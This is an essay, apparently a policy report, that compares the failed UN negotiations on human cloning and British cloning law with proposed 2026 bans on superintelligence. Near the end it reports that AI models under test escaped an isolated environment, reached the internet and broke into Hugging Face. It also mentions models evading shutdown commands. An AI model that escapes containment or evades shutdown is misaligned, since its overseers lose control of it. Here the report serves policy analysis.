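Neither draft came to a vote. On 31 October, Iran proposed a two-year delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of mostly Muslim states. The legal committee, on which every UN member has a seat, took up the motion on 6 November. The rules allowed two speakers on each side, and the United Nations press record summarises their speeches:

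- Belgium supported the delay, although it sponsored the narrow draft, because a vote on either draft would be divisive and scientists would know more in two years.
- India also supported it. All states wanted to ban reproductive cloning, its delegate said, but they did not agree on how to do it.
- Uganda opposed it. The country belonged to the Islamic group but also sponsored the total ban, and its delegate said that the matter was as urgent as when France and Germany had raised it.
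- Spain opposed it for the same reason and added that the rules contained no procedure for postponing an item in this way.

The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. A tie would have defeated it. France, Germany, Britain, Belgium, China, Japan and India voted for the delay, and the United States, Costa Rica, Italy, Spain and Australia voted against it. Nigeria's delegate, who wanted a total ban, said the committee had already deferred the question for one year and asked whether it would next defer it for four.

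The Center for Genetics and Society claims that supporters of a total ban had the votes to begin talks on their own terms, and that the vote to delay ended any real chance of a binding treaty. They may well have had the votes, given how close they came to defeating the delay, but they probably could not have obtained an effective treaty. Some countries that supported research cloning had reportedly said they would boycott such talks, and a treaty binds only the states that join. Those likely to stay out included Britain, China and Singapore, whose laboratories the treaty most needed to cover.

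Supporters of a total ban tried once more in December 2003, when Costa Rica took a new draft directly to the full Assembly. The draft would have restarted talks the following year and removed the word "reproductive" from the title of the planned convention, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year* reports that delegates reached a compromise shortly before the session. The Assembly cut the delay from two years to one and did not vote on the draft.

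### From a treaty to a declaration

The two camps returned in autumn 2004 with much the same drafts. More than sixty states sponsored the total ban and more than twenty the narrow one. Spain had dropped out of the total-ban group, which Arsanjani thinks may reflect the more relaxed views of its new Socialist government. Angola, Chile and Malawi also withdrew as sponsors. President Bush had appealed to the Assembly in person for a total ban.

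South Korea proposed another year's delay so that scientists could hold an international conference. The committee postponed its decision until after the American presidential election of 2 November, and Arsanjani notes that a new president might have changed the American position. Bush won, but his government gave up its campaign for a treaty because neither side had enough support to get one.

On 19 November, the committee agreed to work on a declaration, with a text from Italy as the starting point. Its central demand, as quoted by the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, was that states "prohibit any attempt at the creation of human life through cloning". Marc Pecsteen, a Belgian diplomat, said there was no full agreement on the text, only on using it as a basis for more talks. Bernard Siegel, who campaigned for research cloning, was pleased and expected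 that a declaration, whatever its wording, would not discourage countries that wanted to do the research.

That November, supporters of the narrow treaty gave up a binding ban on creating cloned children, and supporters of the total ban gave up any means of constraining the countries that allowed research cloning. Supporters of the total ban could still win a majority for their moral position.

### The votes of February and March 2005

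A working group met for three days in February 2005 and did not reach agreement. Its Moroccan chairman, Mohamed Bennouna, had proposed his own text and then withdrew it. Honduras took it over and brought it to the legal committee on 18 February. The committee normally decides by consensus, but that afternoon it held five votes. The roll calls are in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

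1. Honduras asked the committee to consider its text before the older Italian one. The committee agreed, by 69 votes to 39 with 39 abstentions.
2. Belgium wanted the preamble to quote the article on reproductive cloning in the UNESCO declaration of 1997. The committee agreed, by 59 to 47 with 41 abstentions.
3. Belgium wanted to delete a paragraph that called on states to protect human life in the life sciences, a much wider and more controversial subject than cloning. The committee refused, by 57 to 48 with 42 abstentions.
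4. Belgium wanted the paragraph on cloning to call for an outright ban on reproductive cloning, and for a ban on other forms only "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The committee refused, by 55 to 52 with 42 abstentions.
5. The committee approved the whole text, by 71 to 35 with 43 abstentions.

The Belgian delegate complained that it was unacceptable to adopt a declaration on human cloning that did not clearly condemn the cloning of a child. The new words in the preamble partly met his complaint, but 47 states, including the United States and Costa Rica, had voted against quoting a sentence whose message they supported. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005), Costa Rica's delegate explained that his side had held back amendments of its own out of commitment to the working group's text, and that Belgium's amendments were aimed at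 destroying consensus.

The vote on the cloning paragraph was the last chance to put an explicit call for a ban on cloned children into the main part of the declaration, and it failed by three votes. Germany, which had started the process with France to obtain such a ban, abstained. Germany then voted for the final text and France voted against it. The German delegate said afterwards that it was "not a day to celebrate", since fewer than half of the UN's members had supported the declaration.

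On 8 March, the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent. The states in favour still made up only 44 per cent of the 191 members. The Assembly also called on states to prohibit genetic engineering that might be contrary to human dignity, to prevent the exploitation of women, and to pass laws to put these measures into effect.

The official result remains 84 in favour, but some accounts give higher totals. The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 in favour and 33 absent, so it probably counted three absent states as supporters. *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, by the campaign group C-Fam, reaches 90 by adding six absent states that asked to go on record as supporters. Seven states, not six, told the UN afterwards that they had meant to vote yes. One was Russia, whose delegate told the Assembly that he had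 voted for the text, although the roll call lists his country as absent.

### How states read the same words differently

The Assembly called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with ...". Two phrases in this sentence let states disagree about what it required.

"Inasmuch as" can mean "because". On this reading, all human cloning is incompatible with human dignity and states should ban all of it. The phrase can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the incompatible forms, and each state could decide which those were. Arsanjani notes that the French version has *dans la mesure où* and the Spanish *en la medida en que*, both closer to "to the extent that". The Chinese delegate told the committee that the phrase was mistranslated in the Chinese version.

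The other difficulty was the phrase "human life". Costa Rica and Belgium had worked on an earlier text together, and according to Costa Rica's delegate, Italy then joined them and made "a small but clever change" from "being" to "life". A government can accept that a five-day-old embryo in a dish is human life, in the sense that it is alive and human, without accepting that it is a human being. A state could therefore have supported a declaration that said "human being" and gone on cloning embryos for research, but if it did so under the new wording, opponents could accuse it of breaking its word.

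Delegates interpreted the final wording differently. The American delegate said that the UN had called on its members to prohibit all forms of human cloning. According to the United Nations press record, South Africa's delegate said that the wording was "deliberately ambiguous" to leave room for research, and that research cloning was consistent with it because the research aimed to protect human life. Britain's delegate agreed that the text was ambiguous and voted against it for that reason, saying that his government could not in good faith support wording that others could interpret as a call for a total ban.

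Journalists mostly took the American view. The Washington Times (2005) described the vote as a victory for the Bush administration, which had worked for the declaration behind the scenes. Even UN News reported, in *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), that the Assembly also wanted to ban cloning for medical treatment.

Vague wording had worked for the UN before. Arsanjani recalls that when states were drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Brazil wanted it to say that human beings are in the image of God. The drafters chose words that believers and non-believers could each accept for their own reasons, and no state voted against the result. But they disagreed about why people have rights, while the delegates in 2005 disagreed about what governments should forbid. Vague wording could not hide the later disagreement for long, because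 it would show in whether British scientists cloned embryos.

The European protocol of 1998 is also vague, since it lets each state define "human being". But the vagueness affects only cloned embryos, and any state that joins must ban the cloning of a child. Some UN delegates proposed a similar solution, but the supporters of a total ban would not accept it.

### Why neither side would accept the other's treaty

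People who believe that a human embryo has the moral status of a person had a serious objection to a treaty that banned only the creation of cloned children. Under such a treaty, a scientist could create a cloned embryo as long as he did not let it grow into a child. The American delegate said that no one should ever produce a human life in order to destroy it for the benefit of another. The Vatican, which takes part in UN debates without a vote, argued that the world could not take two roads, with some people sacrificing human beings for a privileged few and others unable to accept it. Delegates who held this view thought the narrow treaty would ignore the creation of cloned embryos, which laboratories had already begun, and ban only the creation of cloned children, which nobody was yet doing.

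Supporters of a total ban also worried about women in poor countries. Research cloning requires human eggs, and Nigeria's delegate predicted that developing countries would have to supply the millions of embryos that scientists would want. Britain's delegate replied that researchers would need only a small number of cell lines to match most patients, because his country had set up a stem-cell bank that could grow more cells from each line and share them. He was assuming that other countries would share their cells as Britain did.

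Governments that allowed research cloning, or wanted to keep the option, thought a total ban would require them to give up possible treatments for millions of sick people because of a belief many of their citizens did not share. Singapore's delegate said that no state should hold sway over others in matters of values and belief. South Korea's delegate said that research cloning under strict rules could spare countless people needless suffering. Nobody had yet treated a patient using research cloning, so the benefits were uncertain, but a total ban would have prevented anyone from finding out whether it worked. Some of these governments also had an economic interest in the research.

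A country that opposed a total-ban treaty could have stayed out of it and kept the research legal. But it would have been outside the world's only treaty on human cloning, and might have seemed to tolerate cloned children. Britain's delegate complained that even the non-binding declaration might confuse people about whether the research was acceptable, and a treaty would probably have caused more confusion.

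The Islamic group wanted time for its members to study the science. Arsanjani reports that some supporters of research cloning welcomed this, since they expected states to be less inclined to ban the research once they knew more about its medical promise. Supporters of a total ban were unenthusiastic about further expert briefings for the same reason. By insisting on consensus, the Islamic group also avoided a quarrel with powerful states on either side. Arsanjani thinks it had another motive, because the UN was also negotiating a treaty against nuclear terrorism and some of the group's members wanted states to settle that by consensus too, as they did in April 2005.

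### Did linking the two kinds of cloning cost the world a treaty?

Several delegates blamed the supporters of a total ban for the failure. Singapore's delegate said those supporters had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared. Britain's delegate said the Assembly had missed the chance to adopt a convention against reproductive cloning because some states would not accept that others might permit research under strict controls.

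The charge has a good deal of truth in it. The original proposal would have left countries free to keep or pass stricter laws. Supporters of a total ban could have signed it and gone on campaigning for a second treaty. They treated its silence about research cloning as permission, although a treaty against one practice does not normally authorise another.

Costa Rica's delegate replied that consensus had been impossible because a small group of states rejected any reference to human life. His side had far more sponsors than the narrow draft in 2003 and 2004, and it won the final votes, so it could fairly ask why the minority's view of the embryo should set the limits of the treaty. Its objection also became stronger during the talks. France and Germany had left research cloning out of their proposal, but Belgium's 2003 draft listed regulation as an acceptable way for a state to deal with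 it. A government that regarded the research as killing would have had to agree that regulating it was acceptable.

The supporters of a narrow ban therefore made the deadlock worse. But they moved to Belgium's position only after the United States and others had rejected the French and German proposal, which ten of the later opponents had been willing to sponsor in 2001. Most of the blame probably belongs to the states that insisted on a wider treaty. How much the world lost is harder to judge. Only about half of the Council of Europe's members had ratified its narrow protocol nearly twenty years after it opened for signature, and a worldwide treaty might have done no better.

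A treaty on superintelligence could split states over large training runs, much as a ban could split Congress. The UN delegates could not compromise on research cloning because many of them thought it was wrong in itself, and they could not bargain over whether an embryo is a person. But few people think training a large AI model is wrong in itself. Those who want to restrict training runs worry about what the runs could lead to, so states can bargain over how large a run to allow.

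### What happened after the vote

Governments that opposed the declaration made clear that they would ignore it. Belgium and Sweden said they did not feel bound by it, and Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning. Japan had decided in July 2004 to let scientists make cloned embryos for research under strict conditions, and its delegate said this policy would not change. China, India, South Korea and the Netherlands also stressed that the declaration was not binding.

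Countries' votes on the declaration did not reliably match their own laws. Canada and Norway had banned both reproductive and research cloning but voted against it. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration without consensus, and Canada's delegate objected that the committee had strayed into reproductive rights. Russia supported the declaration but hoped that states would leave room for research cloning.

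Some supporters hoped that it would lead to more. Nigeria's delegate called it a stepping stone to a convention against all cloning, and Hungary's hoped that it was not the final stage. In 2007, researchers at the United Nations University reviewed the negotiations and concluded that international regulation was a necessity. They suggested three ways forward:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a body of independent experts, could take up both kinds of cloning.
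- The General Assembly's legal committee could examine whether customary international law already covered cloning. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states follow them consistently and regard them as law, so this might have produced a binding rule without a treaty.
- UN bodies could promote wider debate, so that poorer countries had a say.

UNESCO's committee set up a working group in 2008, chaired by Toivo Maimets of Estonia, to consider whether anything had changed since 2005 to justify a new attempt. In its report, the group criticised the university's researchers for staying within the old debate and mostly describing what states could not achieve. It thought states would never reach consensus as long as they argued about the moral status of the embryo. It recommended that states separate reproductive cloning from all other embryo and stem-cell research and ban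 it in a binding convention, as France and Germany had proposed in 2001.

The working group also thought that induced pluripotent stem cells had changed the question. Researchers had recently learned to make these cells, which behave much like the stem cells in an embryo, from ordinary body cells. Doctors could hope to get a patient's own stem cells this way without making a cloned embryo, which weakened the medical case for research cloning. But the group warned that the new cells might one day make it possible to clone a person without starting from an embryo. A treaty that defined cloning by the Dolly technique would not cover this, so the group proposed to define reproductive cloning by the act of placing a manipulated embryo in a womb.

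No convention followed, and the General Assembly does not appear to have reopened the negotiations. The only worldwide agreements against human reproductive cloning are still the non-binding ones from UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the General Assembly.

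## Defining in law a thing nobody has made

UNESCO's working group worried in 2008 that a treaty written around the Dolly technique would not cover the next cloning method. Britain had already had this problem with its embryo law, whose drafters forbade cloning but described a different method from the one that later produced Dolly.

### An embryo law that missed Dolly

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up a licensing system for IVF clinics and embryo research. Anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo in a laboratory without a licence commits a crime. Parliament also listed a few things the regulator could never license. One was replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from elsewhere, which is apparently how the drafters expected cloning to work.

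The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1990 this looked harmless, because every human embryo anyone had seen came from an egg and a sperm. But the Roslin team used no sperm, and they removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. On a literal reading, a scientist who did the same with human cells would have needed no licence and broken no prohibition.

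Ministers maintained that the Act did cover cloned embryos. In January 2001, Parliament widened the purposes for which scientists could get embryo research licences, partly to allow research cloning. Bruno Quintavalle took the government to court on behalf of the Pro-Life Alliance, a small anti-abortion party. The Alliance opposed all cloning, but it argued that the Act did not regulate cloned embryos. If it won, ministers could no longer claim to have cloning under strict control and would have to go back to Parliament.

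On 15 November 2001, Mr Justice Crane ruled in the Alliance's favour in the High Court. For the moment, the 1990 Act did not stop anyone in Britain from making a cloned embryo and putting it in a woman's womb. The government rushed a bill through both Houses, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that the words about fertilisation only fixed the moment from which the Act protected an embryo. Parliament could not have meant to leave out embryos made in some other way, because in 1990 it did not know there was another way. He gave the example of an old Act about dogs. A court could not stretch it to cats, but could apply it to an animal that people did not regard as a dog when Parliament passed the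 Act but do now.

Judges can sometimes repair a definition that science has overtaken. In Quintavalle this took sixteen months, and the first judge had interpreted the same words the opposite way. The judges could see what Parliament was trying to do, and a cloned embryo was plainly the same sort of thing as the embryos Parliament had in mind. A judge deciding whether a new AI system was a superintelligence would have no agreed example to compare it with. Quintavalle was also not a criminal trial, where a defendant facing prison can ask the court to resolve real doubt about a statute's meaning in his favour.

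### One observable act

The 2001 Act made it an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The offence did not contain the word "clone", so the drafters did not have to decide how alike two people must be to count as clones, or whether a child with another woman's mitochondria counts as a copy. A prosecutor had to prove that someone had placed an embryo in a woman and that the embryo had not been created by fertilisation.

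Transferring an embryo to a womb happens all at once, on a particular date and in a particular place, and the patient is always a witness. It is also conveniently timed, after any research scientists might want to do on the embryo and about nine months before a child is born. The boundary was clear, though opponents of research cloning never accepted it.

The drafters had worked quickly and left gaps. The offence covered only transfer to a woman, so it did not apply to a doctor who put a cloned human embryo into an animal, which Japan's law of 2000 forbade. They also did not foresee a way of making a copy that begins with fertilisation.

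### How cell reprogramming reopened the question

In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto added four genes to skin cells from mice and turned them into induced pluripotent stem cells, the cells that later made UNESCO's working group reconsider the case for research cloning. The laboratory did the same with human cells a year later. Such cells do not form a working placenta, so on their own they cannot grow into a baby. In 2009, several teams got around this in mice:

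1. They took a two-cell mouse embryo, made by ordinary fertilisation, and fused its two cells with an electric pulse. The result had twice the normal number of chromosomes. An embryo like this can form a placenta but very little of a body.
2. They injected reprogrammed cells into it.
3. They put it in the womb of a mouse. The original embryo supplied the placenta and the injected cells grew into the pup.

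The scientists made the pup without transferring a nucleus into an egg, yet it was a near-exact genetic copy of the animal whose cells they had reprogrammed. No one is known to have tried this with human embryos.

A law that defines cloning as nuclear transfer would not cover this method. Under the British Act of 2001, the defence could argue that the embryo in the womb began with an egg and a sperm, and the prosecution could argue that the embryo that mattered came into being when the reprogrammed cells were added. The German law of 1990 and the European protocol would work better, because they describe the result, a genetic copy, and leave the method open.

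A group led by Bernard Lo, who also chaired the working group on research standards for California's stem cell programme, proposed new wording for bans on reproductive cloning. According to *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* in Biopolitical Times, the group found that state, national and international rules variously addressed nuclear transfer, the creation of genetically identical humans, "replication", the transfer of cloned cells to a womb, and asexual reproduction. It recommended banning the transfer into any uterus, human or animal, of "a totipotent entity that is nearly identical genetically" to a person who is living or has lived. Totipotent means able to develop into a whole organism.

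This wording keeps transfer as the forbidden act and no longer mentions technique. By writing "entity", the group also avoided the argument in Quintavalle over what counts as an embryo. The wording covers a little more than it needs to. If a clinic splits an IVF embryo in two, freezes one half and brings the other to birth, transferring the frozen twin would be an offence because it is nearly identical to an existing person. Few people would object to that, but a definition by result usually covers some cases its drafters did not have in mind.

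In 2008, the British Parliament took a different approach, replacing the 2001 Act with a rule that only a "permitted embryo" may be placed in a woman. A permitted embryo comes from an egg from a woman's ovaries and a sperm from a man's testes, and nobody has altered its DNA or added cells to it. The ban on added cells rules out the method used in the mice. Using any technique that doesn't produce a permitted embryo, including one not yet invented, is illegal until Parliament allows it, as it did in 2015 for a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria. Legislators could write the rule this way because everyone knows how an ordinary embryo comes about. An ordinary AI system would be much harder to describe, because developers change how they build AI systems every year.

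### The bans proposed in 2026

Three texts from autumn 2026 would forbid superintelligence. The first is a British bill introduced by Alex Sobel. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI write the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below follow that draft, whose definition matches the one in the introduced bill almost word for word, as quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. Details of the American bill come from the summary by Sanders and Casar and a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The third text is a city ordinance from Bloomington, Indiana, whose terms appear in local news reports and in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

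| | British cloning Act, 2001 | Sobel bill, 2026 | Sanders and Casar bill, 2026 | Bloomington ordinance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Human embryo created otherwise than by fertilisation | AI that can seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself |
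| Forbidden act | Placing it in a woman | Developing, deploying or operating it | Developing or deploying it | Distributing or deploying it in the city |
| Precursors | Not covered; research cloning needed a licence under the 1990 Act | Ban on automated AI research and on improving four listed skills; monitoring of computing power | Pause on AI trained with 10²⁵ operations or more; limits on systems that could help to create superintelligence | Not covered |
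| Maximum penalty | 10 years in prison | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; forced closure for companies | Fine of $2,500 a day |
| Enforcer | Police and prosecutors | Home Secretary, through inspectors | New federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | City police and lawyers, at their discretion |
| Exit | None | None | Pause ends once the department is fully staffed and has set rules; none for the ban | May lapse if Indiana passes a law of its own |

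Sobel's bill is the most detailed. Its definition depends on what an AI system could do to the state, so a system could be more intelligent than any human and still be lawful if the police and the army could control it. A system's legality could also change as their defences improved or weakened. A prosecutor could hardly prove that a system can neutralise the armed forces without letting the system attempt it, so the definition would probably seldom decide a case.

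The rules on precursors would have most of the practical effect. ControlAI lists four skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the AI system can do it with no meaningful human direction. A developer who sets out to make a material improvement in one of these skills would commit the offence of developing superintelligence, even if the system was far from meeting the definition of superintelligence. Meaning to do good, following a voluntary safety code or researching something else would be no defence. The Home Secretary would also have to issue rules on precautions, such as filtering training data, and justify them to Parliament every six months.

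Automated AI research would be a separate crime with the same penalties. Research counts as automated only if the AI system decides the goals or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each stage. A company might therefore stay within the law by paying somebody to approve each stage. For the four skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the draft has no such rule for research. The draft also has smaller errors, including a penalty clause that refers to the wrong subsection. Quintavalle gives British drafters reason to worry about such flaws.

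Computing power would stay legal. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers, the amounts supplied and the known purposes, and would have to report any suspicion that someone was using computing power to break the law.

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government declined, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Private members' bills seldom become law, even when ministers have no objection, because Parliament gives them little time.

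Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. Both versions went to committees. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the next one convenes that month, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors, has called on her party to make it a priority from the first day.

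Under their definition, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard reports the first test more strictly, as requiring a system to surpass people in most fields. If the looser version is more accurate, companies may already sell systems that come close. The sponsors' speeches suggest a third test. In the announcement by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar called for a ban on AI systems "too powerful to control". A system can match people at most things and still obey them, so a ban based on ability would cover more than a ban based on loss of control.

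### Bloomington's ordinance

Bloomington's city council passed a resolution against artificial general intelligence in the summer. On 4 November it voted 7–0 for an ordinance that forbids anyone to distribute superintelligence to a home or business in the city. Campaigners celebrated the ordinance as the first law in history to ban superintelligence. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote it, conceded that the city could not currently enforce it. He said that a fine of $2,500 a day would not matter to OpenAI, but that hundreds of cities with the same ban would force state and federal lawmakers to act. He also hoped the ordinance would give individuals grounds to seek court orders against AI companies.

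Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she said that passing a law "carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle", and that the council had not settled how the city would identify violations or what authority it had over them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity. The council can override her on 2 December with six votes (Askins, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, 2026). Seven members voted for the ordinance, so it may still become law, although Rollo has told the mayor that he is open to revisions.

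Thomson's objection applies much less to the cloning bans. In 2001, British ministers did not have to explain how anyone would recognise a violation, because fertility clinics already held licences and recorded every embryo they transferred.

### How a ban would end

Lo's group wanted the cloning ban to last until there was "persuasive evidence of safety and also societal agreement" that cloning was acceptable, and they wanted a long public debate before any decision to permit it. They did not want cloning to become legal just because a legislature had failed to renew a ban, as happened in Russia in 2007.

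In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence with almost the same two conditions. The prohibition would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomington's ordinance originally set a number for each condition. According to RedState, scientists had to be 99.9999 per cent certain of safety and more than 95 per cent of registered voters had to agree, so a voter who stayed at home would count as a no. The council dropped the voting requirement before passing the ordinance.

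Scientists can learn more about whether cloning is safe without cloning a child, by cloning animals, following their health for years and comparing them with animals conceived normally. Evidence about the safety of superintelligence is harder to get. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He expects that under a ban only an officially approved group could do this, giving it a monopoly that might itself be dangerous.

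Sobel's bill would not create such a group in Britain. Its prohibitions bind the government as well as companies, and research would not be a defence. As a result, nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence to test it. Researchers would have to study weaker systems and argue that the findings carry over, much as they would argue from sheep and monkeys to people. That argument may be harder to make for superintelligence than for cloning, because weaker systems are not capable enough to pose the danger people fear.

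### Whether superintelligence has a moment like transfer to a womb

Ball made this argument in a debate with Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute. *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, includes the transcript. Ball's main objection was that a ban needs a statute that defines superintelligence, and he thinks any definition would also cover technology that people would want.

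Ball described a system he expects to exist by about 2030. It has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and sped up several sciences, including AI research, and it writes software and reasons about law better than anyone. Ball does not think it would pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. The American bill would cover it as superintelligence because it exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Bloomington's definition would probably cover it too, if speeding up AI research counts as improving itself. Sobel's definition would cover it only if it could overpower the state, but his ban on automated AI research, which carries the same maximum sentence, might apply. Ball's objection therefore succeeds against the texts as drafted, provided he is right that such a system would be safe.

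Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, objected to Bloomington's ordinance on similar grounds. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", and said nobody would know what that meant. He also thinks AI may already have passed the threshold. But legislators have found ways to write drug laws. They list banned substances by name and add new ones as chemists invent them. In 2016, the UK Parliament went further and banned the supply of almost anything that produces a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, medicines and ordinary food. So a law can forbid things that do not exist yet by describing their effects. Testing for those effects would be much more dangerous with superintelligence than with a drug, because the effects that define superintelligence include the overthrow of a government.

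The AI equivalent of transferring a cloned embryo to a womb might be releasing a system to the public, which is the point Bloomington's council chose. Release is public and has a date. RedState objects that a police officer who found the app open on an office computer could not tell whether the software behind it met the definition, but a regulator could examine the few companies able to build such a system. A more serious problem is that a ban that applies only at release may come too late. MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, reports that in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Unlike a cloned embryo in a dish, an AI system can do damage outside the laboratory while its makers are still testing it.

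Rollo suggested a different point. He told Indiana Public Media that AI systems do a growing share of the work of training AI, that the share will soon be close to 100 per cent, and that superintelligence would appear then. A company could at least measure this share. But a share that rises month by month has no obvious place to set a legal limit, and AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would follow.

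### Making developers prove that a system is safe

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Drug companies must show independent experts that a medicine does more good than harm before selling it, and the builders of a nuclear reactor must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. He would similarly require AI developers to show, for instance, that a system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that they can keep it under control. If a company could not show this, the regulator would refuse permission.

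Tegmark's main illustration was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would be foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. He wrongly claimed that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. American regulators never approved it for morning sickness, because a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, and most of the children it harmed, perhaps 10,000, lived in other countries. The true story supports his argument better, because Kelsey could block the drug without knowing which harm to look for, since the company had to satisfy her first.

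Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash, and he said nobody yet knows what the corresponding statements about an AI model would be. He also worried that AI is so general that a regulator would have very wide powers, and that people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened would press for rules such as a requirement that a model cause no unemployment. Tegmark replied to the first point that the law could set an overall level of acceptable risk and leave companies to work out how to meet it, which assumes that somebody can calculate the risk.

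Tegmark also underestimates how much a licensing law depends on definitions. Britain's 1990 Act was a licensing law, and it failed in the High Court because the judge decided that a cloned embryo did not need a licence, which made the regulator's standards irrelevant. An AI licensing law would also have to define which systems need a licence. Tegmark suggested covering any system that credible experts thought might cause harm, and companies would dispute that test in court. He is right that it is easier to write than a definition of superintelligence, since it can be too broad without banning anything outright.

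The proposal faces a more immediate obstacle in the United States. The Standard reports that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

### Listing forbidden skills

Sobel names four precursor skills in an attempt to ban things that evaluators can already test. For example, evaluators can give a model a hacking task in a closed environment and see whether it succeeds. The American bill would have its new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to get around shutdown commands.

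Ball has shown that an observer can commit to such a test in advance and recognise when it has been met. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI models that might help someone carry out catastrophic cyber or biological attacks, because he doubted that the next models would be able to. He said he would change his mind if someone showed him a model capable of deliberate, reflective reasoning. OpenAI then released one, o1, which performed much better than earlier models in mathematics, biology and hacking. A year later, Ball supported SB 53, a narrower Californian law. His test was based on a capability, though he was deciding whether to support targeted rules, which are far short of a ban.

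Skills are harder to ban than transfer to a womb, because a dangerous skill can also be useful. A model that can break into a network can also help its owner find the weak points before a criminal does. ControlAI's list even includes designing vehicles or robots capable of causing physical harm, with no meaningful human direction, if they present a substantial risk to the public. Ball's imagined scientist of 2030 would probably have several of the forbidden skills. A list also covers only what its drafters thought of, which is the weakness Tegmark found in a rule about arms and legs. The British drafters of 1990 listed the wrong kind of nuclear transfer. Sobel's bill would let the Home Secretary add skills by regulation, which helps if someone notices the new danger in time.

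Ball would rather regulate the places where AI meets the physical world. Someone who designs a virus with an AI model still has to order the genetic material, and the supplier can screen the order. Of all the proposals in the debate, this one is closest to the cloning offence, because it restricts a necessary physical step, not knowledge. It works for pandemics because that step is known, but nobody has identified such a step for a superintelligence that its makers could not control.

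### Counting operations

The American bill avoids the problem, at least for the pause, by using a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. It would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so one chip would need more than 300 years. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and in practice several weeks. A company has to plan and pay for such a run, so it knows beforehand whether it will reach the threshold.

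A defendant could not argue, as the Pro-Life Alliance did, that what was in the laboratory fell outside the legislature's definition. But the training-compute threshold has no direct connection with superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that much computing power to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore cover successors to ordinary commercial products. It would also stop work on many products already in use, because companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems.

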